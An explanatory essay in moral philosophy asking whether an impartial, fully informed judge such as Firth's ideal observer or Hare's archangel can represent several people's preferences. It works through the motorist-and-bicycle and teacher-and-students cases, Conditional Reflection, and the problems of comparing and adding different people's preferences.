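# Can one impartial, fully informed judge's preferences represent the preferences of several people?

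## Ideal observers, archangels and what it means to represent a preference

An ideal observer is an imaginary judge who knows all the facts that bear on a moral question, has nothing to gain from the answer, and reasons without mistakes. Like the "reasonable person" in law, though only loosely, the ideal observer is a standard against which ordinary people can check their own reactions. Some philosophers also use the ideal observer to explain what makes an act right. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, defends a family of theories in which an act is right *because* an ideal observer would approve of it, and there is no prior fact about rightness for the observer to detect.

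Most moral questions involve people who want different things. The English philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) thought he could show that an impartial, fully informed judge, who knows what everyone wants and how strongly they want it, would take all of those preferences into account and reach a single verdict that is fair to everyone. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what it means for the judge's preferences to "represent" other people's.

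### Firth's observer

The modern discussion starts with Roderick Firth's 1952 paper on what moral statements mean, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. As Adler (2016) summarises it in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Firth's answer is that "x is morally right" means that any ideal observer would approve of x. The observer is omniscient about non-moral facts, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that each trait in such theories removes a common source of error in human judgement, such as missing information or a bias in one's own favour.

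The restriction to *non-moral* facts keeps the definition from being circular, since an observer who already knew what was right would explain nothing. Firth required the observer to know all the non-moral facts, even the melting point of tin when judging a burglary, because limiting the requirement to "relevant knowledge" would make the definition circular again. To call a fact irrelevant to an act is to say that an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way with or without knowing it, so the notion of relevance already presupposes the observer.

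Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, suggested a way to define relevance without circularity. His test starts with an impartial person who has no beliefs, adds true ones, and counts as relevant any fact that changes the person's reaction. Firth replied that facts work in combination. An observer might know that a man and a woman are unmarried but not that they are engaged. Learning that the man has married someone else would then produce no reaction, although he has broken a promise. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, repairs Brandt's test by adding the facts in every possible order and counting a fact as relevant if removing it changes the reaction in at least one order. Nobody could carry this out, but it does seem to avoid the circularity. On either version, the observer knows what people prefer wherever it matters, because their preferences are non-moral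 facts.

Second, Firth's observer is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, at the same time and as vividly as if it were perceiving them. He thought people treat strangers worse than siblings partly because they can't imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly. That is plausible about people, but Campbell objects that imagination alone doesn't produce concern, and that a vindictive observer could use it to work out how to hurt someone more effectively.

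The remaining traits are easier to explain. A disinterested observer has no stake in which particular person wins or loses. A dispassionate one has no grudge, jealousy or infatuation affecting its reaction, and a consistent one doesn't approve of an act today and condemn the same act tomorrow. "Otherwise normal" means human in all other respects, but Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

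Nothing on this list makes the observer care about what anyone wants. Firth considered adding love and compassion but decided against it, because he thought that knowledge and disinterestedness already supply whatever these contribute to a *judge*. In a 1972 summary of the theory, Hare described the observer as "equally benevolent" to everyone affected and, as Campbell points out, mistakenly cited Firth for this. Firth's observer may know that a woman desperately wants something, imagine exactly what it is like to want it, and still approve of an act that frustrates her, for example because the alternative would break a promise. Such an observer takes her preference into account as one fact among others, so it's a stretch to say that the observer represents her.

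The idea has eighteenth-century forerunners. Adam Smith held that to weigh our own interests against someone else's, we must look at both "with the eyes of a third person". People construct this impartial spectator in imagination from long experience of judging and being judged. David Hume noticed that sympathy fades with distance, and thought people correct for this by adopting "steady and general points of view", since otherwise they could hardly talk to each other about anyone's character. Whether either of them held an ideal observer theory is controversial. Smith's spectator is much more modest than Firth's observer, and on Ben-Moshe's reading it compares people's interests while leaving each within that person's own perspective, without merging them into one system of desire.

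### The archangel and the prole

Hare's judge comes much closer to merging several people's preferences into one. *Moral Thinking* (1981) describes an "archangel", a being with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge, and no human weaknesses", as quoted on the Oxford reference page *Philosophers*. Faced with a new situation, the archangel at once takes in all its properties, including the consequences of each available act. It then frames a universal principle for acting in that situation, which it can accept whichever role it were to occupy. It is not partial to itself or its friends. The opposite figure is the "prole", who has the human weaknesses to an extreme degree, cannot think critically at all, and relies on intuitions and rules of conduct.

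The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that the names stand for two roles that each of us learns to switch between, not two classes of people. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple principles, mostly from their upbringing, such as keeping promises and not killing. These principles sometimes conflict. *Critical* thinking, the archangel's kind, settles the conflicts and also selects which simple principles are worth teaching.

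The selection can favour a cruder rule over a more accurate one. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition, if everyone applied it correctly. But people who are tempted misapply it by persuading themselves that their marriage is already over. A critical thinker who knows this may therefore recommend the flat prohibition.

Hare used the two levels to answer the familiar objection that utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do whatever produces the most good overall, would have a sheriff execute an innocent suspect to prevent a lynching. He replied that our horror at this belongs to the intuitive level, and that critical thinking can endorse our having it. Bernard Williams objected that such a reaction is a way of seeing the situation, and that nobody can see it that way while also seeing it as the archangel does,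 with the reaction as a mere means to satisfying preferences. I read this as a problem for human beings, who have to be both figures at once.

Williams's reply does not affect the archangel, which has only one way of seeing. *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy* (Munzer 1984) explains that Hare also excludes appeals to moral intuition at the critical level. An unwelcome verdict alone would therefore not have persuaded him. A counterexample to the archangel on Hare's own terms has to show that a step in the archangel's reasoning fails.

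### From the logic of moral words to a method

Firth's observer is part of a definition. He held that moral statements are true or false depending on how ideal observers would react. Hare denied that moral judgements state facts in this way. He started from the logic of the word "ought" and tried to derive a method of thinking from it. The archangel is someone who follows that method perfectly.

The argument depends on two features of "ought". Moral judgements are prescriptive, which means that whoever sincerely accepts one is committed to acting on it. They are also universalizable, which means that whoever makes one must make the same judgement about any situation that differs only in who occupies which role. In Hare's early example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, under a law that lets creditors jail their debtors. B can consistently decide to jail A. But if B says that he *ought*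 to jail A, he must accept that C ought to jail him. Even if B owed nobody anything, his judgement would still cover the hypothetical case in which he is the debtor.

Preferences matter in Hare's argument because, in his words, "to have a preference is to accept a prescription". Since moral principles can't mention particular individuals, equal preferences must get equal attention whoever has them. Hare also claims that someone who fully knows another person's preferences will acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to himself in that person's place. Later writers call a principle of this kind Conditional Reflection, and the case of the motorist and the bicycle depends on it. The conflict between two people then becomes a conflict within one, to be settled as a prudent person settles conflicts among her own desires. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, gives the example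 of compulsory vaccination, where a few people will suffer serious side effects. Someone who considers every position in turn, including theirs, can still endorse the policy, because the wish to avoid a rare harm weighs less than the wish for protection in all the other positions.

The result is preference utilitarianism, on which one ought to do what best satisfies everyone's preferences, each weighted by its strength. Few philosophers have believed that Hare succeeded in deriving this from the meaning of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks how he could prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads to equal weighting. Munzer argues that Hare's linguistic method is less secure than he supposed, and that his utilitarianism probably rests on a substantive moral intuition. Hare conceded that people can escape the argument by making no moral judgements.

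These doubts about the derivation are serious, but they matter less for the archangel, because someone could drop the claim about language, adopt the method as a moral proposal, and still want to know whether it can be carried out.

### One judge or a community

Talk of "the" ideal observer hides a choice. Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so Adler classes it with theories that rest moral facts on a whole community of ideal advisors, that is, idealised people whose preferences fix the facts. Several later theories use advisors who are improved versions of actual people:

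- Peter Railton identifies a person's own good with what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, but moral wrongness with what "we the people" would disapprove of if informed and impartial.
- Brandt proposed that an act is wrong if it goes against any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for the agent's society, and kept a one-person version in reserve in case they didn't all support the same code.
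- Michael Smith ties reasons for action to the desires on which all fully rational agents would converge.

A community of advisors needs either a guarantee that its members agree or a rule for when they disagree (a later case covers whether informed judges would agree). This problem doesn't arise with one judge, because the moral ranking just is that judge's ranking.

Adler distinguishes combining the moral views of judges from combining the interests of the people affected. A single judge, such as the archangel, avoids the first problem but still has to combine what the motorist wants with what the cyclist wants.

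### Strength, scales and units

In philosophy and economics, preferences are comparative, meaning that a person prefers one option to another or is indifferent between them. Suppose Ana prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. The numbers 3, 2, 1 can represent this ranking, and so can 100, 2, 1. On an *ordinal* scale only the order of the numbers matters, so the large gap between 100 and 2 doesn't measure how much she prefers the concert.

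A *cardinal* scale gives meaning to the gaps. The standard way to build one uses gambles. Offer Ana a choice between the film for certain and a ticket that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. When *p* is low she takes the film, when it is high she takes the ticket, and at some point in between she doesn't mind. If that point is 0.8, then with home at 0 and the concert at 1, the film goes at 0.8. Provided her choices among gambles are coherent enough, the same procedure places every other option, and the result is her expected-utility function. (Whether it measures how much she wants things, or partly her taste for risk, is a question that John Harsanyi's argument will raise.)

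The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If *u* is such a function for Ana, then so is

*v* = *a* × *u* + *b*, for any *b* and any positive *a*,

just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. What survives every such change is the ratio between gaps. The step from home to the film is four times the step from the film to the concert, whichever numbers one uses.

Ben, too, likes staying home least, but he likes the film best and puts the concert at 0.3 by the same method. They will spend the evening together, and a judge proposes to add up their numbers.

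| | Concert | Film | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Sum, with Ana's numbers multiplied by ten | 10.3 | 9 | 0 |

The film wins in the first sum and the concert in the second, although both sets of numbers describe the same preferences and choices for Ana. Each person's gambles fix their scale except for the choice of unit, so we can't tell from the gambles how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's. Giving everybody a scale from 0 to 1 settles this by assuming that the distance from worst to best matters equally to both of them, but Ben may hardly care how the evening goes.

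Hare proposed to supply the unit by finding a way "to reduce comparisons between other people's preferences to comparisons between our own". The archangel asks what it would prefer if it were put in Ana's position there and then, with Ana's preferences. It does the same for Ben, then compares the two preferences it now has. If this works, Ana's and Ben's preferences can both be measured on the archangel's own scale.

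An archangel can reproduce people's preferences only if there are definite facts about those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, and another who does it without having felt any prior wish to. Feeling and action are both signs of a preference's strength, and here they conflict. There may be no fact about which person had the stronger preference, in which case even superhuman knowledge won't help the archangel compare them.

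### Three demands on a representative

With this in place, "the judge accurately represents everyone's preferences" turns out to contain at least three separate demands.

One is about *direction*. Whenever a person prefers one option to another, the judge should have a preference about the same matter that points the same way. Ana's and Ben's preferences point opposite ways, so the judge's final ranking can't reproduce both. The judge has to reproduce them before it forms that ranking, at a stage where it holds both preferences as its own.

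Another is about *strength on a common scale*. The judge must get right both the proportions within each person's preferences and how the gap between film and concert for Ana compares with the same gap for Ben. The table shows how much can depend on that comparison.

The last requirement is *one overall ranking that reflects everyone's preferences*. It is less clear how much the ranking must depend on each person's preferences. A common minimum, which Adler and other social choice theorists call the weak Pareto condition, is that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must put the preferred option higher. This is surely too weak, because a judge who copied Ana's ranking and ignored Ben's would always satisfy it. In at least some cases, a change in Ben's preferences alone should change the verdict.

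A judge can meet some of these demands without the others. A perfect record of everyone's preferences and their strengths does not rank the options. A show of hands between two options produces a ranking that everyone can influence, but it discards all information about how strong their preferences are. Hare's claim is ambitious because the archangel is supposed to meet all three demands through a single exercise of imagination, followed by ordinary prudence. The cases test the demands in turn, starting with the smallest possible conflict, between a motorist who wants to park and the owner of a bicycle in the way.

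## Two people: the motorist and the bicycle

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare discusses a motorist who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. The owner mildly dislikes other people moving it, and the question is whether the motorist ought to move it anyway. Hare compares this with a case in which the bicycle is the motorist's own. Moving it is then a moderate nuisance and having nowhere to park a much greater one, so he moves it, and nobody would call this a moral problem. Hare thought that a motorist who fully understood a stranger's objection would be in much the same position, because he would have acquired the objection himself. He could then say that "both the conflicting preferences are mine".

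Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, reconstructs this kind of reasoning with numbers, using positive numbers for preferences in favour of an act and negative numbers for preferences against it. Suppose the motorist's preference for moving the bicycle has strength +3 and the owner's preference against moving it has strength −2. A preference utilitarian adds these up, gets +1, and concludes that the motorist should move the bicycle. Hare wants to reach the same verdict without assuming at the start that we should add preferences up.

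### Reversing the roles

If the motorist thinks that he *ought* to move the bicycle, universalizability commits him to the same judgement about a second case, exactly like the first except that he is the cyclist. Rabinowicz finds the phrase "in somebody else's shoes" misleading here, because in the second case the motorist also has the cyclist's body, character, beliefs and desires. If he merely asks himself whether he would mind, he'll probably say no because he has never cared much about bicycles, even though with the cyclist's desires he would mind.

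Universalizability requires the motorist to judge the two cases alike, but it doesn't settle which of their features, such as how much each person minds, should decide the judgement. Munzer points out that Hare first proposes effects on people's preferences as "candidates" for this role and, one section later, treats them as established. Munzer's rival candidate is whether God finds the act acceptable. A more ordinary one is that the bicycle is someone else's property. Someone who believes that people should leave each other's property alone can apply this principle to himself, whether he is the motorist or the bicycle's owner, without asking how strongly anybody minds. Hare would probably place the principle at the intuitive level, or count it as one more preference for the motorist to weigh. That reply assumes that critical thinking weighs preferences, which is the point in dispute.

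Suppose that preferences do count. The motorist knows that in the reversed case he would be against moving the bicycle, with strength 2. By Conditional Reflection, he now acquires a preference of −2 about what should happen in that case. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, calls this a "conditional preference" and stresses that it is an actual preference, which the motorist has here and now, about a hypothetical case. In his own example, someone thinks that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam. She imagines being Fred, reluctance included, and acquires an equal reluctance with regard to that case. If it is stronger than her wish that Fred should pay, she will conclude that he ought not to. (The example leaves out the people whom Oxfam would help, and they might well change the result.)

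The motorist now has a preference of +3 about the actual case and one of −2 about the reversed case. He could consistently move the bicycle today and wish that, in the reversed case, the other man would leave it alone. But if he judges what ought to be done, he must prescribe the same thing for both cases. So, on Rabinowicz's reading of Hare, he takes one of his preferences and tries to extend it to the other case. If he extends the +3 to the reversed case, it outweighs the −2 there. If he extends the −2 to the actual case, the +3 outweighs it. He can therefore prescribe moving the bicycle in both cases, and this is his moral judgement. If the strengths were +2 and −3, he would instead prescribe leaving the bicycle where it is in both cases.

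| About the actual case | About the reversed case | Preference that wins in both | Verdict | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −2 | +3 | Move the bicycle | +1 |
| +2 | −3 | −3 | Leave it | −1 |

The match with preference utilitarianism doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the motorist's preference has strength *a* and the cyclist's opposing preference has strength *b*, the motorist's wins when *a* is greater than *b*, which is exactly when the utilitarian sum, *a* − *b*, is positive. If the two are equal, neither wins and the sum is zero. The match holds because each preference is opposed by only one other, and it can fail with three or more people, as the next case shows.

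In the two-person case, the motorist only has to know which preference is stronger, not by how much, so +300 against −2 leads to the same verdict as +3 against −2.

If the cyclist reasons the same way, he starts with −2 about the actual case, acquires +3 about the case in which he is the motorist, and extends the stronger preference. He too concludes that the motorist ought to move the bicycle. Sobel, in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism*, explains that if Hare's argument is sound, archangels never disagree in their moral judgements. He adds that we should look to archangels for advice rather than copy what they do. An archangel at the wheel might happily drive around for an hour looking for another space, but what matters is what it would prescribe for the actual motorist, who hates driving around.

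### Knowing a preference and having it

All of this depends on the −2 that the motorist acquires. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if I know how strongly the cyclist objects, I must know that I would object just as strongly in his exact position. This is hard to deny, since his exact position includes his objection. The second is that I can't know I would object that strongly unless I *now* object, equally strongly, to what would happen to me in that position.

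The second claim is known as Conditional Reflection, a name that comes from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. As Rabinowicz states it, if I fully know what I would prefer in some imagined situation, I must now have a preference of the "same sign, same strength" for the case in which I am in that situation.

Often these do go together. A man who dislikes olives knows that if he liked them, he would order them. If you ask him what he wants on his plate in that case, he will presumably say olives. Now take a vegetarian who knows that if she had grown up on a cattle farm, she would prefer steak to lentils. If you ask her what she wants for dinner in *that* case, she may well say lentils. She needn't be ignorant of how steak tastes to people who love it, and she needn't think that there is anything wrong with farmers' children. She just doesn't want to eat animals, whoever she turns out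 to be. (Rabinowicz's own counterexample is a preference that I now regard as corrupt, which is the subject of the case about the sadists.)

Hare would have to say that the vegetarian doesn't fully know what it is like to want the steak. This kind of reply is somewhat plausible for severe suffering. If I imagine being in that state and feel no aversion to it, you may reasonably suspect that I haven't understood it. The reply is much less plausible for a mild aversion to having one's bicycle moved. The motorist could surely know all about that aversion and not care, particularly as he will never be the cyclist.

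Hare can reserve "full knowledge" for people who have acquired the preference, but then full knowledge requires more than information. Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact and can still be unmoved, and Campbell's vindictive observer uses a perfect grasp of other people's feelings against them. If such observers are possible, knowledge and imagination alone don't produce the −2, and Hare has to explain what else is needed.

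Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, notes that this step was new in *Moral Thinking*. Hare had earlier claimed that he could derive utilitarianism using only the logic of the moral concepts and facts about what people want. But a thesis about what it takes to know a preference isn't about "ought" or any other moral word, so Coetzee reads Hare as having quietly moved beyond his original programme.

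### The word "I"

Hare defends the step by claiming that the word "I" is "in part prescriptive". Suppose someone is being maltreated and hates it, and I am told that I am about to be put in his situation, with his preferences. According to Hare, when I think of the person in that situation as *me*, I both pick out a person and take his side, so I now have the same aversion to the treatment as he has.

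There is some truth in this, since it would be very odd to say "that will be me, and I don't care in the least what happens to him". But Hare says that by calling someone "I" we express "at least a considerably greater concern" for that person's preferences than for other people's, and this concern may still be weaker than the person's own preferences. A motorist might take the cyclist's side in the reversed case, but at half strength. He would still get the right answer if the true figures were +3 for himself and −2 for the cyclist. But if they were +2 and −3, he would acquire only −1.5 and wrongly conclude that he ought to move the bicycle.

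The prescriptive meaning of "I" can't be too strong either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hare illustrates this with Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo. If calling Napoleon "I" committed me fully to his wishes, I could never prescribe his defeat for the case in which I am Napoleon, and so I could never prescribe that all men like Napoleon should lose. Likewise, the motorist could never extend his +3 to the case in which he is the cyclist. Hare therefore says only that we prescribe the satisfaction of these preferences *other things being equal*. The meaning of "I" must then both give the cyclist's objection its exact strength and allow a stronger preference to defeat it, which is a lot to derive from a pronoun. Sobel also criticizes the claim that Hare's premise is analytic, or true simply because of what "I" means.

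Even if "I" has some such force, it isn't obvious which of the cyclist's preferences it covers. He may object because he will have to go looking for the bicycle, or because he hates the idea of strangers touching it, even if he never finds out. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes a "sympathetic" reading of "I", which covers only his preferences about his own experiences, from broader readings that would include his dislike of strangers touching the bicycle. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences. The choice of reading could easily turn a −2 into a −3, and it's hard to see how we could settle it from the logic of a pronoun.

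Another doubt is about who the person in the reversed case is. Hare held that "I" carries no description, so each of us might have been anyone. He even thought that I can consider being a stove or a tree, though doing so is pointless because I can't care what happens to me if I am one. The encyclopedia entry questions how this can be a genuine possibility. If my being Napoleon were a possible situation like any other, logic couldn't dictate my attitude to it. Coetzee goes further and argues that we can't make coherent sense of who the person in the reversed role is. If so, the motives that the motorist is supposed to regard as his own are not really his, and they give him no reason to act.

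Rabinowicz's account of why Conditional Reflection is attractive helps to explain the worry. He regards it as an expression of self-concern, which extends to hypothetical circumstances as well as actual ones. The motorist has good reason to care what would happen to him if he broke a leg or took up cycling. But in the reversed case he has kept nothing of his own, not his body, his memories or his tastes. It seems to me that someone could be prudent and well integrated and still feel no *self*-concern about that case.

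Hare could have asked the motorist only to imagine what it is like to be the cyclist, without supposing that he is the cyclist, but this would not guarantee sympathy of strength exactly 2, which Hare needs. The encyclopedia entry suggests that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon, without supposing that I am Napoleon, might be enough to give me mixed feelings about the outcome of Waterloo. The motorist might likewise come to feel some sympathy for the cyclist, but that sympathy could have any strength.

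### A demand of rationality

Rabinowicz suggests that we might treat Conditional Reflection as a requirement of rationality and not as a conceptual truth, so that it describes "ideally self-integrated and self-confident preferrers". A motorist who violated it would be failing to unify what he wants now with what he knows he would want, but he wouldn't be misusing the word "I". This reading suits the archangel, who is supposed to have no such failings. But it means giving up Hare's claim that the logic of our words settles the matter, and it requires a separate argument to show what exactly is irrational about the vegetarian.

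Such an argument exists for beliefs. Bas van Fraassen defended a similar principle, on which someone who knows how strongly she would believe something in some situation must now believe it equally strongly, conditional on that situation. He showed that someone who violates this principle is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together guarantee she loses money.

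Here is how that can happen. Carla thinks that rain tomorrow is as likely as not. She knows that if it rains, she will put the chance that the organisers cancel a match at 80 per cent. But when she considers the case of rain today, she puts that chance at only 50 per cent. A bookmaker who knows this makes three deals with her:

- Today Carla sells him, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if the organisers cancel. The deal is off if it stays dry.
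- Today she also buys from him, for 15p, a ticket that pays 30p if it rains.
- If it does rain, she buys the first ticket back for 80p, which by then she considers a fair price.

If it stays dry, she has lost the 15p. If it rains, she has received 50p and 30p and paid 15p and 80p, so she has again lost 15p. In general, if she thinks the probability of rain is *r*, the fair price of the rain ticket is 30*r* pence, and she is certain to lose that amount.

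The formula also shows that the argument fails if *r* is zero, because the guaranteed loss is then zero. Rabinowicz suggested in 1989 that a similar Dutch book might be available against people who violate a reflection principle for preferences. He later saw that this wouldn't help Hare, because the motorist has zero probability of ever being in exactly the position of the cyclist in front of him, so nobody can make him pay for his attitude to the reversed case.

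Conditional Reflection could still be a requirement of rationality for some other reason. But the most familiar way to show that an attitude is irrational is to show that it will leave the person worse off by her own standards, and the motorist can ignore the principle without being worse off by his. Appealing to his integrity or self-confidence comes close to asking him to identify with the cyclist, and the principle was supposed to establish that he should.

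### Where the common unit comes from

Hare's account of interpersonal comparison depends on the same step. Once the motorist has both preferences, comparing them should be no harder than deciding whether he would rather have a parking space or leave his own bicycle where it is. People make such comparisons every day. This seems to remove the theoretical problem of comparing one person's scale with another's, because both preferences now belong to one person.

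We still need to explain why the cyclist's objection is 2 on the motorist's scale. Conditional Reflection requires the motorist's acquired preference to be *as strong as* the cyclist's. Suppose the motorist tries to imagine their positions reversed and ends up with −2. Either there is a fact about whether he got it right or there isn't. If there is, the cyclist's objection already had a definite strength relative to the motorist's wishes before he imagined anything. Imagination then lets him discover how the two compare, which requires a common scale. Rabinowicz observes that Hare more or less takes such a scale for granted, and Rabinowicz accepts one too for the sake of the argument.

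Alternatively, Hare could say that the exercise *creates* the comparison. On this view, to call the cyclist's objection weaker than the motorist's wish means that someone who had fully imagined both positions would have a weaker preference about the cyclist's than about the motorist's. This would supply a unit, but a separate one for each person who does the imagining. Suppose the motorist ends up with +3 for his own position and −2 for the cyclist's, while the cyclist, after equally careful thought, keeps his −2 and acquires only +1 for the motorist's position. The motorist concludes that he ought to move the bicycle, and the cyclist concludes that the motorist ought not to. Neither is wrong about how strong the preferences are, because on this view there is no independent fact about their relative strength.

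Hare can't accept this result, since his archangels are supposed to agree. He might insist that complete information would lead everybody to the same figures. Perhaps it would, but the obvious explanation for that agreement is that the two preferences were already comparable in strength. So I think the method assumes a common unit without supplying one. It may still be a good way to *find out* who minds more, which is all the motorist needs to know in the bicycle case. As Munzer reports, Hare also held that in everyday moral thinking we already believe we can compare the strengths of different people's preferences. But the role reversal gives a sceptic about these comparisons no reason to change her mind.

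Even as a way of finding out what someone prefers, the method works better for some preferences than for others. Hare wrote that unless he feels a preference as intensely as the other person does, he hasn't fully represented that person's situation to himself. According to the encyclopedia entry, this fits suffering, which involves a desire that one is bound to feel, but many of our desires are dispositions that we don't feel. The cyclist may be in a shop, not thinking about his bicycle. He still has a mild aversion to anyone moving it, because he would be annoyed to see it happen and would say no if asked. The motorist has no present feeling to reproduce, so he has to estimate the strength of the objection from what the cyclist would say or do, as anyone else would.

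### Daskal's narrower argument

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, tries to save part of this. His reconstruction draws on Gibbard's, a sensible place to start because Hare wrote that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right". Daskal finds an important problem in the argument and offers a less ambitious argument in its place.

The crucial distinction is between preferring and prescribing. Hare applied Conditional Reflection to both, because he took a prescription to be the expression of a preference. Daskal treats them separately and uses a notion of moral prescription weak enough for everyone to accept. When I consider what I would prescribe if I were someone else, I can step back and ask whether I would be right to prescribe it. If I decide that I would be wrong, it is hard to see why knowing that I would prescribe it should commit me to it now. Hare thought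 that we can't step back from our preferences in this way, and Daskal is uncertain whether we can.

In Daskal's restricted argument, I have to reflect only the tendencies to prescribe that I take to be "evaluatively informed". He doesn't think that this alone leads to utilitarianism, but it does place real constraints on moral judgements. It also helps Gibbard and Harsanyi, who defend near-utilitarian conclusions in a different way. Their side would like to be able to tell a person who objects to an arrangement, "You'd have agreed", and Daskal thinks that the restricted argument vindicates this retort.

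The change matters for the judge's role as a representative. Daskal accepts that if I think other people fail to recognise their own worth, perhaps because of how they were conditioned, I may have to give their interests more weight than they do. Suppose the cyclist objects only mildly because he was brought up to think his convenience matters little. Hare's motorist gives the objection the same weight as the cyclist does, −2, and moves the bicycle. A motorist who follows Daskal might have to treat it as a −4 and leave the bicycle where it is. This may well be the better decision, but the −4 comes partly from the motorist's opinion of what the cyclist ought to think of himself, and the cyclist would still say that he minds only a little.

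## Three people: the teacher and the waiting students

The motorist only had to work out which of two preferences was stronger. With three people, two weaker preferences may together outweigh a strong one, and Hare's method has to account for that. Hare wrote that cases with many people "present less difficulty than at first appeared" once every conflict between people has become a conflict within one person.

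Rabinowicz tests this with an example. A teacher has arranged to see two students, John and Mary, without fixing a time, and the secretary phones him at home to say they are already waiting. The weather is beautiful and he would much rather cycle to the office than drive, but the students want him there as soon as possible. Suppose that his preference for cycling has strength +4, John's preference against it −3, and Mary's −2. The sum is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell the teacher to drive.

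### Preferences that never meet

The teacher imagines one situation in which he is John and another in which he is Mary, each time with that student's desires. By Conditional Reflection, he acquires a preference of −3 about the first situation and −2 about the second. Together with his own wish, this gives him the list (+4, −3, −2). Suppose this works, despite the doubts raised in the motorist case. Each preference on the list then has the right direction and strength, but the teacher still has to reach a verdict.

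Hare then treated the list like any conflict among one person's wishes, such as that of a man whose bicycle is in the way of his car. But that man's two wishes are about one situation, so if he parks, he has to put up with moving the bicycle. The teacher's preferences are about three different situations. If he cycles today, he gets what he wants in the actual situation, and he doesn't go against his wish about what should happen if he were John, because he isn't John.

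Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits it to G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, McDermott had made much the same point in 1983. Hare needs the analogy with prudence at this point, but it fails because without a conflict there is nothing to balance.

Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a book-length defence of Hare's theory, thinks that Schueler misread the argument. On his reading, Hare first extends one of the two wishes, as the motorist did, rather than weighing a wish about today directly against a wish about an imaginary case. That seems right, and it is why the method gave the motorist a sensible answer. The problem comes from the number of preferences involved in each imagined situation.

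### One preference at a time

Suppose the teacher extends his +4 to the situations in which he is John and in which he is Mary. It outweighs the −3 in the first and the −2 in the second. He can therefore prescribe cycling for all three situations, and he concludes that he ought to cycle. If he instead starts with the −3 and extends it to the actual situation, the +4 outweighs it there. John's and Mary's preferences are never weighed together in one situation, so they cannot "join forces", as Rabinowicz puts it.

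More students wouldn't change the result, because this procedure compares preferences one pair at a time and the strongest single preference always wins, whoever has it. If a hundred students were waiting, each with a preference of −3, the teacher's +4 would outweigh each of theirs separately, even though the sum of all the preferences would be −296.

It can also defeat a majority that wants something done. Elstein imagines an agent and a second person who equally want the agent to do something, and a third person who is slightly more strongly against it. If the strengths are +2, +2 and −3, the sum is +1, so a utilitarian would favour the act, but the −3 outweighs each +2 separately. Elstein reads Hare a little differently and concludes that the act is morally optional. On his reading, the agent can't prescribe the act when he imagines being the third person, but he also can't prescribe against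 it when he imagines being the second, because that comparison leaves out the third person's preference. Neither reading adds together the two preferences in favour.

An archangel who reasoned this way would reach a verdict, but it would hardly represent everybody. The teacher would still cycle if Mary stopped minding altogether, or if she brought fifty friends who mind as much as she does.

### Pretending not to know who one is

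In Persson's own example, as Rønnow-Rasmussen reports it, a motorist wants to park where two cyclists want to leave their bicycles. His desire is stronger than each of theirs but less than twice as strong, so he too wins against each cyclist separately but loses when their desires are added together. Persson points out that we can add preferences only if they concern the same possible world, and these don't.

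His suggestion is that the agent should set aside his knowledge of which person he is. The teacher knows that one of the three people has a preference of +4, one of −3 and one of −2, but he pretends not to know which of them he is, and gives himself an equal chance of being each. The expected value of cycling is then

⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × (−3) + ⅓ × (−2) = −⅓,

and he takes the car. Since he might be anybody, all three preferences now bear on the same choice. The economist John Harsanyi had already used this device for an impartial observer, who is the subject of the next case.

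Hare didn't want Persson's device, because he thought that rational preferences rest on all the available information and the device requires the agent to ignore some. Persson saw this himself and called the addition "highly problematic" for Hare. Rabinowicz's version of the complaint is "pretence in, pretence out". The teacher knows that he is the one with the bicycle, and if he only pretends to accept the premises, he has no reason to accept the conclusion for real. Rabinowicz also doubts that someone deciding what to do could keep up the pretence, since he would have to decide how to treat John while supposing that he may be John. An archangel who merely gives advice would avoid this last difficulty, but would still have to disregard something it knows.

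In his reply to Persson, Hare kept the agent's knowledge the same but changed what the agent has to imagine. On his revised account, the motorist should imagine a single world in which the same situation occurs several times and he takes each role in turn. It is hard to see how one person could be first the motorist and then each of the cyclists, so Hare supposed that the situation might recur long after everyone who first lived through it had ceased to exist. He thought the motorist could still imagine being each of these people despite the gaps in time.

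Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this works only for readers who share Hare's view of personal identity, on which a person could survive with neither physical nor mental continuity. Hare's approach also changes the motorist's question, which was what to do on one occasion when two other people want the same space. Hare gives him several occasions, each with its own preference, and preferences about different occasions, like preferences about different worlds, don't conflict.

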